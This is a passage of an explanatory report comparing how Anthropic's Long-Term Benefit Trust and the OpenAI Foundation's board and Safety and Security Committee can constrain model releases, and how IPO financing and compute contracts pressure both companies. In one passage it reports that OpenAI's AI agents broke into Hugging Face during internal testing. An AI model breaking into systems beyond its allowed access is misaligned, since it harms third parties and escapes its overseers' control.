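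While the founders hold 50.1 percent of the vote, they do not need the protection of staggered terms, and annual elections let them quickly replace the three directors they elect. If an investor later bought most of the Class A stock, annual elections could give it all three seats at a single meeting. Staggered terms, with one seat up for election each year, would stretch that to three meetings, and the Trust's four directors could still outvote the investor's three. Staggered terms would matter more if the Class T share had also ended, because the investor would then need to win at two annual meetings to get a majority of the seven seats. That would give the old board a year or more to find another buyer or change the investor's mind.

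### The trustees

Anthropic says that the trustees own no equity in the company and are independent of its management and investors. The Trust is designed to have five trustees. Anthropic's board chose the first five in 2023, and the trustees have since elected their own successors to one-year terms, so neither shareholders nor management formally appoints them. Because the terms are short, a trustee who falls out with the others may soon be replaced.

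The membership has changed in character. The early trustees included Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to keep AI systems under human control. TheWrap counted at least two with links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long worried about AI. More recent trustees come from public life and academia:

- Richard Fontaine is a national security expert.
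- Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar is a specialist in law and international affairs who helped lead California's working group on frontier AI models, as Anthropic noted when he joined. Neil Buddy Shah chaired the Trust at the time.
- Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, joined in July 2026.
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist whose team helped discover that the expansion of the universe is accelerating, joined on 21 October 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*.

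Stubbs joined the Trust five days before the S-1 became public. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expected the offering to put increasing pressure on the company's unusual governance. The four trustees are independent-minded and have reputations to lose, which makes them somewhat more likely to refuse the company a favor. But none of them made a career in technical AI safety research, so they may have to rely on Anthropic's staff to tell them how dangerous a model is.

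The trustees' right to information therefore matters, but its published terms are modest. Under the 2023 design, Anthropic must notify the Trust of certain actions that could significantly alter the company or its business. Notice gives the trustees time to object or replace directors, but it does not let them veto the action.

Accounts of the trustees' authority differ. The summary of Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, calls the Trust opaque and says it can stop company decisions. Popular AI reports that the S-1 explicitly denies the trustees authority over daily management and strategy. CNA describes their other role as advising leadership on major decisions about AI risks and effects on society. The Bilanz and S-1 accounts are compatible if the Trust stops decisions by changing directors. A direct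 right to stop a model release would be a far greater power than any Anthropic describes on the cover of the S-1.

The trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive either, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. Anthropic's spokesperson said in 2023 that they could not dismiss the chief executive, the president or any other employee. But a board can dismiss a chief executive, so the trustees could replace any Class T directors who supported him, and the new majority could vote him out.

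A dispute over releasing a dangerous model would go similarly. If Dario Amodei wanted to release it and the Trust's four directors all opposed him, the board could forbid it by four votes to three. The founders could not replace those four directors in a general vote. This is close to the imaginary safety committee in the first section, except that the trustees choose the people who decide rather than deciding themselves, and those directors also have a legal duty to consider shareholders.

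Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee and a lead independent director, according to KSL.com. A committee can examine test results more closely than seven directors with a full agenda. But the board gives the committee its authority and can ordinarily change its members or its task, so the committee can resist management only as long as most of the board supports it.

### Who can overrule the Trust

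Mowshowitz concludes from the S-1 that the founders can overrule the Trust if they act together with the employees. Popular AI describes Class E as voting on specified protections, and Business Standard calls it a tie-breaker on some corporate issues. All three accounts point to the same arrangement, in which the founders need the employees' votes to change certain parts of the structure.

The cover of the S-1 gives no percentage for this override, only that Class E votes on "certain limited matters". If a bare majority of Class E votes were enough, the founders would need to win over just over half of the employees' pledged stock. A fairly small group of employees could block the override if it required 90 percent. The founders could also find it hard to agree among themselves, since Founder LLC makes some of its decisions by more than a simple majority.

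Under the 2023 design, stockholders could change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent if a large enough supermajority agreed. Morley and colleagues called this "a kind of failsafe" that protected stockholders against the trustees. Anthropic said the required supermajority would rise as the Trust gained power, because the company would have more experience with the arrangement and more would be at stake. Neither publication gave the size of the required supermajority.

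loops found that the charter in force in October 2026 gave stockholders no way to override the Trust. Anthropic could convert the Class T share into ordinary stock, but only with the Trust's consent and a supermajority of several classes. loops inferred that the failsafe must be in the trust agreement, a separate contract that was not public at the time.

If that agreement still allows a stockholder override, the founders' new share may have changed how it works, depending on whether the Class F votes count and what majority is required. If the Class F share counts, the founders would start with 50.1 percent of the total vote. They would need about 33 percent of the Class A vote to reach two-thirds of the total, and about 70 percent of it to reach 85 percent. No one could reach either threshold without them, so the failsafe, which originally protected investors from the trustees, would do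 so only when the founders agreed.

Shifting the power to remove the Trust from stockholders to founders and employees helps the mission in one respect. In 2023, a coalition of investors who wanted faster releases might have removed the Trust. If founders and employees now hold that power, a hedge fund that buys a tenth of the company in 2027 cannot remove the Trust or force anyone else to do it.

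But the founders include the managers the Trust is meant to check, and the employees work for those managers. Because management can set the Trust aside if enough employees agree, the Trust cannot reliably bind management to the mission. In the dispute over the dangerous model, the four directors' refusal would stand as long as the employees declined to help the founders override the Trust.

Employees might well decline. Many joined Anthropic because of its mission, and the Class E formula gives the most votes to those who have promised the most to charity. But they also own stock whose price could fall if the company withheld its best model, and they would have to oppose their bosses to vote against the founders. Whether they could vote in secret and how much they would know about the model might matter as much as the formal majority.

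### Is the Trust powerless?

Well before the listing, Stein-Perlman, an independent critic, questioned whether the Trust was a real constraint. In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, he gathered what Anthropic and its lawyers had published and pointed out what was missing. The public knew that a supermajority of stockholders could change the Trust, but not how large it had to be. If a few big investors could quickly form that supermajority, the trustees could lose their power as soon as they used it against those investors.

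He was also suspicious of a clause that lets the company, and stockholders who have owned enough stock for long enough, "enforce" the Trust. This is probably less worrying than it sounds, because enforcing the Trust's rules is different from changing them. A purpose trust has no beneficiaries who could sue if the trustees broke its rules, so someone else needs the right to do so.

His main criticism still has force. Outsiders cannot tell how much protection the Trust gives without knowing the threshold for overriding it, which Anthropic could have published. The secrecy does not show that the threshold is low, but it meant that before the listing Anthropic was asking the public to give it credit for a constraint whose strength only insiders knew.

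Morley and colleagues start from the opposite danger, that the trustees might become reckless or simply judge badly. The trustees own no stock, choose their own successors and answer to no electorate, so nobody outside the Trust could correct them without some form of override. Investors about to put in billions of dollars would ask for one too. This argument justifies having an override but not any particular threshold, and it is strongest for a threshold so high that people would reach it only in an emergency.

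The Trust's designers also considered stability. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days, after staff and investors revolted. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was planning the Trust, told TheWrap that Anthropic's founders "don't want their company to fall apart", but she thought something similar could still happen there. A trust that works through directors acts more slowly than a board that can dismiss the chief executive itself. The delay lowers the risk of a blunder but also gives opponents more time to respond.

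Mowshowitz objects to the people as well as the rules. He expects the founders to run Anthropic more or less indefinitely through the Class F share, and he thinks the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. The recent appointments partly support his view. Bernanke and Fontaine could probably recognize a conflict of interest or a reckless financial plan faster than most AI researchers could, but they would be less likely to catch a flaw in a safety test that Anthropic's own scientists had missed. The directors the Trust has elected also come largely from business. Hastings co-founded Netflix, and Narasimhan runs Novartis, though Narasimhan does know an industry where regulators can keep a profitable product off the market until it passes its trials.

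Anthropic argues that the founders are themselves the safeguard. In the prospectus it calls them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Their record offers some support for this, since the seven gave up their positions at OpenAI and have stayed together for more than five years. The Straits Times contrasts their arrangement with SpaceX, where the recent offering concentrated power in Elon Musk alone. Dario Amodei needs the support of three colleagues to direct the Class F share, and each of them knows the technology well enough to argue with him.

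A group of seven is harder to corrupt or panic than one person. It could also protect the mission if trustees with little technical background elected directors who favored quicker growth, a failure that critics of the Trust seldom discuss. Founders who took the danger more seriously could then use the override to restore caution.

But the case for the founders as stewards rests on their character and judgment, so it depends on them restraining themselves voluntarily. The Class F share protects their decisions from investors, whether they decide to hold a model back or release it. This will reassure anyone who trusts the seven founders, but anyone who doesn't will see it only as removing another group that might have objected.

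The Trust should be strongest after the founders' share and the employees' votes have both ended, because no insider bloc could then overrule it. Mowshowitz expects this to happen well after the date by which Anthropic anticipates a runaway acceleration in AI. If he is right, Anthropic will make its most dangerous decisions while the founders, with the employees' help, can still overrule the trustees.

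## How the OpenAI Foundation controls the company

A charity, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the operating company, OpenAI Group, and a committee of the charity's board can stop the release of a model. The attorneys general of Delaware and California secured these powers before they let OpenAI reorganize in October 2025. OpenAI has no founders' share like the one that gives Anthropic's co-founders a majority of the general shareholder vote. No known rule lets OpenAI's managers overrule the charity as Anthropic's founders, with enough employee support, can overrule the Trust. But nine of the charity's eleven directors also sit on the board of the company they oversee.

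### How the nonprofit kept control

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. In 2019 it added a for-profit subsidiary to raise money and capped what investors could earn. Microsoft's cap was 100 times its first investment, according to Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely’ from its mission*. Profits above the caps belonged to the nonprofit.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control. A public benefit corporation (PBC) would run the business, and the nonprofit would become a minority shareholder and fund work in fields such as health care and education. Some investors had made their investments conditional on a change of structure.

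OpenAI could not easily restructure without the states' involvement. An attorney general supervises charities on behalf of the people they exist to help. For OpenAI, that means "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review in October 2024, hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis, and worked with her California counterpart, Rob Bonta.

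In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. Jennings's office attributes the decision to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. The company still defended the rest of its plan. Its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), sent to Bonta ten days after the announcement, dismissed the objections of a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations as "serious misconceptions".

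This comes close to a binding mission, because officials whom management could not ignore appear to have changed a plan it wanted. But the nonprofit's own board did not defend the mission here. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* points out that the board had started the conversion.

The reorganization took effect on 28 October 2025, after Jennings issued a statement of no objection and Bonta told Fortune (2025) that he would not oppose the plan in court. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), from a campaign that includes a former OpenAI employee, calls the result a substantial improvement on the December 2024 plan but a step down from the old structure. The nonprofit used to manage the business directly but now mainly oversees safety and chooses directors. It also lost its claim to profits above the caps. OpenAI no longer promises that the nonprofit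 will govern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that surpasses humans at many tasks.

Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, had asked a federal court to undo the conversion and remove Sam Altman as chief executive. In May 2026 a jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Files Confidential SEC Paperwork For IPO* (2026). Because the finding concerns only timing, it does not settle whether OpenAI betrayed its charitable purpose. On appeal, Musk would have to overcome the timing problem before a court reached that question.

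### The Class N shares

When the reorganization closed, the Foundation held 26 percent of OpenAI Group's equity, worth about $130 billion, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent.

The Foundation controls OpenAI Group through its Class N shares, not its 26 percent stake. These shares are unrelated to Anthropic's non-voting stock of the same name. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) gives the Foundation's board the sole power to appoint OpenAI Group's directors for as long as the Foundation holds the Class N shares, and only that board can decide to give them up. The Foundation could therefore sell its entire equity stake and still choose OpenAI Group's directors. Bracy (2026) raised this point ahead of the planned listing in *We got California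 to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*.

OpenAI Group also needs the Foundation's written approval before it changes its mission, sells itself or its material assets, issues more Class N shares, or changes its charter in ways that disproportionately harm the Class N holder. It also needs approval to issue new shares that carry a vote on directors, except for Class B shares, which it may issue to pay for acquisitions.

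The memorandum does not state what voting rights the Class B shares carry. If they carry substantial voting power over directors, a large acquisition paid for in Class B stock could weaken the Foundation's control without its consent. OpenAI's prospectus should specify these rights when it is published.

### Removing directors

Other shareholders can remove directors, within limits. Not For Private Gain, citing the company's charter, says shareholders can also dismiss a director by a two-thirds vote. Shareholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Obsolete reported that the Foundation had sole authority to both appoint and remove directors, but the memorandum uses the word "sole" only for appointment.

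The Foundation's ordinary stock makes such a vote hard to win. Its opponents need 66.7 percent of all votes. If votes follow ownership and every share votes, the Foundation has 26 percent, so its opponents must win about 90 percent of the rest. Microsoft could then block them by siding with the Foundation.

If shareholders did succeed, they could remove three of the nine directors a year, and the Foundation would choose the replacements. A director who wants to keep the seat might still consider that shareholders could remove them for being too cautious.

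### What an IPO would dilute

New shares reduce the Foundation's percentage of the equity:

new stake = old stake × old shares ÷ (old shares + new shares)

The Foundation's stake has probably been diluted once already. Engadget's *OpenAI files SEC paperwork to go public* reports that investors put $122 billion into OpenAI at a valuation of $852 billion. If that valuation includes the new money, as such figures usually do, the new investors bought about 14.3 percent of the company. If the Foundation held 26 percent before the round and bought no new shares, its stake would have fallen to about 22.3 percent. Many accounts still put the stake at 26 percent, but Not For Private Gain (2026) valued it at close to $200 billion in September, which is about 23 percent of $852 billion.

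If OpenAI listed at $1.25 trillion and sold $80 billion of new shares, roughly what Anthropic raised, the Foundation's stake would fall from 22.3 percent to 21.0 percent (22.3 × 1,250 ÷ 1,330). The Foundation would still appoint all of the directors, because the new investors would receive no Class N shares.

Dilution affects control indirectly, through the vote to remove directors. If the Foundation's stake fell to 21 percent, its opponents would need about 84 percent of the other votes to dismiss a director, instead of 90 percent. If the Foundation sold all its shares, they would need only two-thirds.

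The stake also gives the Foundation a financial interest that Anthropic's Trust does not have. At the end of 2025, the Foundation held about $140.2 billion in OpenAI equity and another $26.8 billion in rights to shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). If the Foundation had delayed a model and OpenAI's value had fallen by a tenth as a result, the Foundation would have lost about $14 billion on its equity alone.

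The Foundation also holds a warrant, a right to additional shares, that pays off if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this rewards speed where the public might need caution. The directors do not receive the money themselves, and a richer charity can fund more medical research. That makes the motive more respectable than ordinary profit, but it still gives them a reason to release the model.

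### Nine people on both boards

The Foundation can appoint and dismiss the company's directors, but this power gives it control only if the Foundation is willing to act against the company's board. The two boards consist mostly of the same people, an overlap OpenAI defends as a way to avoid "fragmented governance".

Until September 2026, Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, was the only Foundation director without a seat on the company's board. In July, David Vélez, who runs the Brazilian digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs Bank of New York Mellon, joined both boards. OpenAI appointed them as it prepared for a possible listing, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands Board With Fintech, Banking Leaders Ahead Of Potential IPO*. On 9 September, Paul Christiano, one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Trust, joined only the Foundation's board. *OpenAI Report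 Card*, a critical review published a year after the deal, counts eleven Foundation directors after his appointment, nine of them on both boards.

To dismiss a director who had ignored a danger, Kolter and Christiano would need six of the eleven votes, assuming a simple majority and full attendance. Four of the nine shared directors would have to join them in voting against a colleague, and perhaps against a decision those four had approved at the company.

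The Delaware commitments call for at least two nonprofit-only directors within a year, and Christiano's appointment met that deadline by giving the Foundation its second. California's wording is slightly different and says that at least one "current" director besides Kolter would serve only on the nonprofit's board. OpenAI likewise said that a second director would "transition" to that role. Because the Foundation appointed a newcomer instead, nobody had to leave the company's board. *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that this satisfies the agreement, though a strict reader of the California text might disagree.

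A majority of OpenAI Group's directors must also be independent, but the company's board decides which directors qualify. Altman is the only director who works for OpenAI. Vélez and Vince run companies that are OpenAI customers. *OpenAI Report Card* lists the software company Sierra as an OpenAI business partner, and Sierra's chief executive, Bret Taylor, chairs both OpenAI boards. These ties do not show that the directors would put revenue before safety, but outsiders have to take the board's word that the ties do not affect the directors' judgment.

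The shared directors generally have a legal duty to balance several interests at the company, but at the Foundation they owe loyalty to the mission and the public, and an attorney general can act if they neglect that duty. The memorandum requires annual training on the difference, which the company's own compliance chief and outside lawyers deliver.

### When only the mission counts

The duties converge on "safety and security issues", where the company's charter must require its directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

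Suppose the directors are deciding whether the finished model, which would earn $10 billion in its first year, is safe enough to release. Anthropic's board is allowed to weigh the $10 billion against the danger, while OpenAI's is not allowed to count it as a benefit to shareholders. This rule is much stricter than Delaware's PBC statute, and it makes OpenAI's structure stronger than Anthropic's on this point.

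Directors would still have some room to choose the profitable option. The mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and a director could sincerely argue that the $10 billion serves that mission because OpenAI needs the revenue to stay ahead of less careful rivals. A court would find it hard to tell this argument from the forbidden one, especially if the minutes recorded only the argument about the mission.

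The rule's scope is also uncertain. It covers everything that the Safety and Security Committee decides, but OpenAI has not said publicly how it interprets "safety and security" beyond those decisions. The rule clearly covers a decision to release a model that might help someone build a weapon. It may well not cover lobbying against a safety law, and Not For Private Gain says the rule should explicitly cover it. Where the rule does not apply, directors go back to balancing the mission against other interests, including those of shareholders.

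OpenAI's tax filing for 2024 dropped the word "safely" from its wording of the mission, Mint reported, a change that critics have emphasized. The edit may reveal something about OpenAI's priorities, but it does not loosen the directors' duty, because the memorandum protects the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain knew of no public change to the mission since the reorganization.

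The memorandum also requires OpenAI Group to publish the OpenAI Charter, an older statement of principles. OpenAI promises in it to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival and start helping it if that rival comes close to building AGI first. This would be extraordinary for a listed company. Not For Private Gain notes that the promise would have to be in the company's certificate of incorporation to be legally binding, and it isn't, so for now the commitment is voluntary.

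### The Safety and Security Committee

Kolter chairs the Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board. The committee oversees how OpenAI develops and deploys models, and it can require safeguards "up to and including halting the release" of a model, even when the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. A contract between the Foundation and the company must also give the committee an effective right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security.

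Kolter may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and he receives whatever its directors regularly receive. The other committee members may sit on both boards.

This committee has powers very similar to those of the imaginary safety committee in the first section, and it has used them. Kolter testified during the Musk trial that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". Not For Private Gain reports that requests for more information had delayed other models, and that he recalled no pushback when the committee used its authority.

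Kolter's testimony partly answers an objection from Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen, who told The Philadelphia Inquirer in October 2025 that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. Two formal delays count against that view, but Kolter's account does not establish which models the committee delayed, for how long or at what cost. The lack of pushback could mean that managers accept the committee's authority even when it hurts the business, or that the delays cost too little to argue about, so a delay that managers had resisted would have been better evidence of the nonprofit's control.

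The committee also depends heavily on the company for help. Its members are part-time directors. By September 2026, Not For Private Gain had found no public sign that the Foundation employed anyone to support their oversight, and the Foundation had no chief executive. The company must provide the staff and technology that the Foundation reasonably needs for free, and the Foundation's board makes the final decision in any dispute over what it needs. The committee could therefore have more help if the Foundation asked for it.

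Taylor's testimony suggests that the Foundation has not seen this as its job. He called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization" and said the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while the company was testing them internally. The committee's power to halt a release is little help when a model causes harm before release. However, the committee's authority also covers development, and the safeguards it can require could presumably include stopping a test. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warning signs.

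### Who must approve a change, and who must hear of it

The memorandum separates changes that need the Foundation's approval from changes that the California attorney general must hear about in advance.

| Change | Foundation's written approval | Notice to California's attorney general |
|---|---|---|
| New mission for OpenAI Group | Required | 21 days |
| Sale of the company or change of control | Required | 21 days |
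| Charter amendment that weakens the Class N shares | Required if it disproportionately harms the holder | 21 days if the reduction is material |
| New shares that vote on directors | Required, except for some Class B shares | 21 days if a charter change materially reduces Class N rights |
| Less authority for the Safety and Security Committee | The Foundation decides | Advance notice of material changes, no fixed period |
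| Moving either headquarters out of California | Not on the approval list | 21 days |
| A stock market listing | Not on the approval list | Not on the notice list |

The attorney general gets 21 days' notice of a plan but cannot veto it. That gives the office time to study the plan, hire experts at the Foundation's expense and ask a court to stop it. A notice that leaves out required information does not count as filed, so it does not start the 21-day period.

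The committee, which is meant to restrain the company, is less well protected than the mission. The Foundation's board could reduce the committee's authority if it notified the attorney general first. The board's members would have to justify the change under their duty to the mission, but nine of the eleven are also directors of the company.

Disputes under the memorandum go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The memorandum sets no fines, so a court would have to decide on a remedy. OpenAI cannot end the memorandum alone, because both sides must consent in writing, but a future attorney general could agree to end it.

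Even so, this fills a gap in the PBC statute. If someone poisoned a town's water supply with a model's help, the town could not sue OpenAI's directors for neglecting the mission. But an attorney general can sue the Foundation's directors on the public's behalf, for example if they let the committee approve a dangerous release for commercial reasons. Anthropic has no comparable agreement with a state.

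It does leave enforcement to elected officials, who must notice the problem and be willing to fight one of the largest companies in their state. Regular meetings with OpenAI should give them some of the information they need. The public should get some from a report on the mission that OpenAI Group must publish at least once a year. Delaware's statute requires reports less often and allows companies to give them only to shareholders. OpenAI Group had not published its first report by September 2026.

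### Complaints to the SEC and a state investigation

In July 2026 EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofits, wrote to ask the SEC to make OpenAI disclose its governance risks and what they could cost investors, according to *OpenAI IPO治理风险巨大 投资者警惕非营利控制* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial site 中财网. The risks include control by a charity whose legal duty is to its mission rather than to the share price.

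The article also warns that a court might order the company to transfer more equity to the Foundation because the reorganization lacked an independent valuation. This criticism is hard to reconcile with Jennings's decision to hire Moelis to analyze the deal, or with OpenAI's statement that independent financial advisers advised the Foundation's board. It is easier to defend if it means that the public has not seen a full valuation.

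Full disclosure to investors would help the mission. A shareholder who had read that directors must ignore shareholders' returns in safety decisions could hardly claim later that OpenAI had misled investors by following that rule.

 

In May, ten state attorneys general sent the SEC a separate letter about Altman's personal finances. The group, led by Austin Knudsen of Montana, wanted OpenAI to disclose Altman's stakes in companies that do business with it and how its board reviews such deals, according to Legal Newsline's *McCuskey, coalition of AGs urge SEC to review OpenAI*. The letter bears on the Foundation's control because Altman sits on the boards of both the Foundation and the company, though it did not challenge that control.

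*OpenAI Report Card* reports that California has gone beyond writing letters, with Bonta's office announcing an investigation of the Hugging Face incident. The investigation does not have to involve the memorandum, but the state could use it to ask what the Safety and Security Committee knew and whether the directors considered only the mission. In October the Federal Trade Commission also demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic.

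### Charities that already control listed companies

Charities already control some listed companies, so the Chinese article's description of OpenAI as the first is wrong as a general claim. A charitable trust that supports a school for children from low-income families holds most of the votes at the Hershey Company, the American chocolate maker, whose shares have traded in New York for almost a century. In Denmark, the Novo Nordisk Foundation controls about three-quarters of the votes at the drug maker Novo Nordisk while holding little more than a quarter of its capital.

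Investors have bought both stocks for decades, so control by a charity does not by itself prevent a company from going public. But both charities control their companies through shares with extra votes, and they need those companies' profits to fund their work. The Hershey school's purpose does not affect how much chocolate the company should sell.

OpenAI's Foundation also gains when its company prospers, but its mission concerns the product itself. The Foundation might have a duty to keep a model off the market even if the model were legal, popular and very profitable. It would also keep its power over the board if it sold all its ordinary shares. Investors can learn little from Hershey or Novo Nordisk about how a listed company behaves when its controlling charity decides that it should sell less.

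## What a shortage of money would do

Outside investors cannot choose most of the directors at Anthropic or OpenAI, but a lender or supplier can still put pressure on either company. A data center's owner can demand payment for idle machines. A bank can refuse to renew a loan, and an investor in a late funding round can insist on a new corporate structure as a condition of investing. The business partners that hold Anthropic's non-voting Class N stock have these powers too.

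A shortage of cash led MPower Financing, the student lender in the Delaware case, to let its rescuers choose most of its board. The risk of this happening to Anthropic or OpenAI depends on how long the company could pay its bills without new money and which contract clauses would take effect in the meantime.

### Bills that continue during a pause

Anthropic's commitments rose slightly in the last version of its filing before the IPO. On 10 November it disclosed $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Nearly all of the $900.9 billion is for computing power. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that about half is due by the end of 2030, and that Anthropic has another $150 billion to $175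 billion of agreements without a fixed dollar amount.

Anthropic cannot cancel most of these contracts. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* reports that an earlier, confidential draft of the prospectus covered $518 billion of spending with six partners, about 80 percent of which was either non-cancelable or payable regardless of use. Anthropic promised to spend at least $111.1 billion with Google and $110 billion with Amazon, and must pay the difference if it uses less. The main exception is a set of agreements with Elon Musk's xAI, worth up to $84.5 billion through 2029, most of which Anthropic can cancel with 90 days' notice.

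These terms make it more expensive for Anthropic to stop training new models. A six-month halt would save the rent if Anthropic could cancel its contracts, but it would save nothing under the contracts with Google and Amazon. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at least 66 percent of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use. If that share held and all of the $70.7 billion went to compute, halting all of that work for six months would leave about $23 billion of paid-for capacity without its planned use.

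The real cost would probably be well below $23 billion. Anthropic says its customers want more computing power than it can supply, so it could sell them some of the capacity it had used for training. The cost of holding back a finished model would be harder to offset. Anthropic would lose the sales it had planned on and still owe rent on the machines it had ordered to run the model, though it could use them for older models.

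### Funding that depends on revenue

In April 2026 Google promised to invest up to $40 billion in Anthropic, with $10 billion paid at once and the other $30 billion if Anthropic met certain milestones, according to The New York Times' *Google commits to invest up to $40 billion in Anthropic*. Amazon had made a similar offer a week earlier, with $5 billion up front and $20 billion tied to "certain commercial milestones", according to ITPro's *Google once again ramps up funding for Anthropic*.

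Anthropic published the contracts behind these promises as exhibits to its S-1. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie its $30 billion to revenue targets. Anthropic blacked out those targets and the units of computing capacity that Amazon's money depends on.

Such a target can multiply the cost of a cautious decision. To use invented revenue figures, suppose the target is $100 billion a year and Anthropic is on course for $105 billion. If it holds back a model that would earn $10 billion of that, its revenue falls to $95 billion and it misses the target. It then loses $10 billion in sales and up to $30 billion in funding. Losing the funding is not the same as losing revenue, because Anthropic would have given Google shares in return, but it would still leave Anthropic with less cash to pay its bills.

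Anthropic may already have passed the real targets. It agreed to them when its revenue was running at just over $30 billion a year, and by 31 October the rate had reached $81 billion, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic raises $81B in record IPO, eclipsing SpaceX debut*. Google may also have less money to withhold, because any stock it bought alongside the IPO reduced what it would provide under a separate financing facility, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option and TPU Use* (2026). Without the blacked-out numbers, outsiders cannot tell whether delaying a release would cost Anthropic any of Google's money.

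### Broadcom's notes

Anthropic's contract with the chip company Broadcom has harsher terms. Anthropic leases specialized chips that Google and Broadcom designed together, and Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of the rent in convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Anthropic receives no cash from the notes and can use them only to pay this rent.

The notes carry 9 percent interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt every quarter. The rate is 13 percent on notes issued during what the contract calls a "Breach Period". UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*, which summarizes a Fortune report, links the higher rate to missed revenue conditions. It adds that the notes could then convert into shares at 85 percent of the market price. On the full $42 billion, the first year's interest would be:

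- at 9 percent: 42 × (1.0225⁴ − 1) = $3.9 billion
- at 13 percent: 42 × (1.0325⁴ − 1) = $5.7 billion

The conversion discount could cost existing shareholders more than the interest. A holder who converted $42 billion of notes at 85 percent of the market price would receive shares worth about $49.4 billion.

Anthropic could lose access to some of Broadcom's credit, worth up to $42 billion, when it most needs the money. It warned investors that certain defaults could make a large part of its lease obligations due immediately and also limit its use of the credit to pay them, according to Reuters' *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 bn to lease its chips*. Anthropic has also put cash in a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit and may have to add more. It acknowledged "potential conflicts of interest" in relying on one company for both hardware and credit.

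But Broadcom would also suffer if Anthropic could not pay. Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and Blackstone are arranging or providing $63 billion for a new company that will buy Broadcom's chips and lease them to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying and the equipment sells for less than 72.5 percent of the outstanding amount, Broadcom must cover the difference. For example, if $60 billion were outstanding and the chips sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would owe $23.5 billion. Its maximum liability on this deal is about $43 billion, and it took on up to $29 billion more in an earlier deal, according to Khaleej Times' *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion* (2026).

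Broadcom would therefore have good reason to give Anthropic more time to pay, especially as these chips are harder than Nvidia's to lease to someone else. It would be just as keen for Anthropic to earn more. During the negotiation, Broadcom would probably ask about any profitable model that Anthropic had finished but was holding back.

### How long Anthropic's money would last

Anthropic held $131.8 billion at the end of September and added $91.6 billion from the IPO, including the extra shares the banks bought by using their full option, and $26 billion from the private placement, according to Nairametrics' *Anthropic IPO proceeds hit $93.5 billion as underwriters exercise extra share option* (2026). The total is $249.4 billion before fees, which are small enough to ignore.

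A stress test can show how long this would last if growth stopped. It is easy to count compute twice in such a test, because Anthropic's current costs already include the compute it uses now, and much of that falls under the same contracts as the future commitments. The safest method is to take compute out of the current costs and put the committed payments in its place:

closing cash = opening cash + revenue − other costs − compute commitments

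The assumptions are:

- **Revenue.** The flat case repeats the third quarter's $16.96 billion four times a year, for $67.8 billion. The other case halves that at once, to $33.9 billion.
- **Other costs.** Anthropic's operating costs in the third quarter were $17.5 billion, its revenue plus a loss of $567 million. Compute took 58 percent of revenue, or $9.8 billion. The remaining $7.7 billion comes to $30.8 billion a year, and Anthropic makes no cuts.
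- **Compute.** Anthropic pays $70.7 billion in the first year. Half of the $900.9 billion falls due by the end of 2030, and it pays the rest of that half evenly, at about $117 billion a year. The committed capacity covers all its needs.
- **Other money.** Anthropic borrows nothing, draws no Broadcom notes, gets nothing more from Google or Amazon and earns no interest.

| | Flat revenue | Revenue falls by half |
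|---|---|---|
| Cash after one year | $216 billion | $182 billion |
| Cash after three years | $56 billion | $46 billion short |
| Money runs out | Mid-2030 | Spring 2029 |
| Money runs out without the IPO and private placement | End of 2028 | Spring 2028 |

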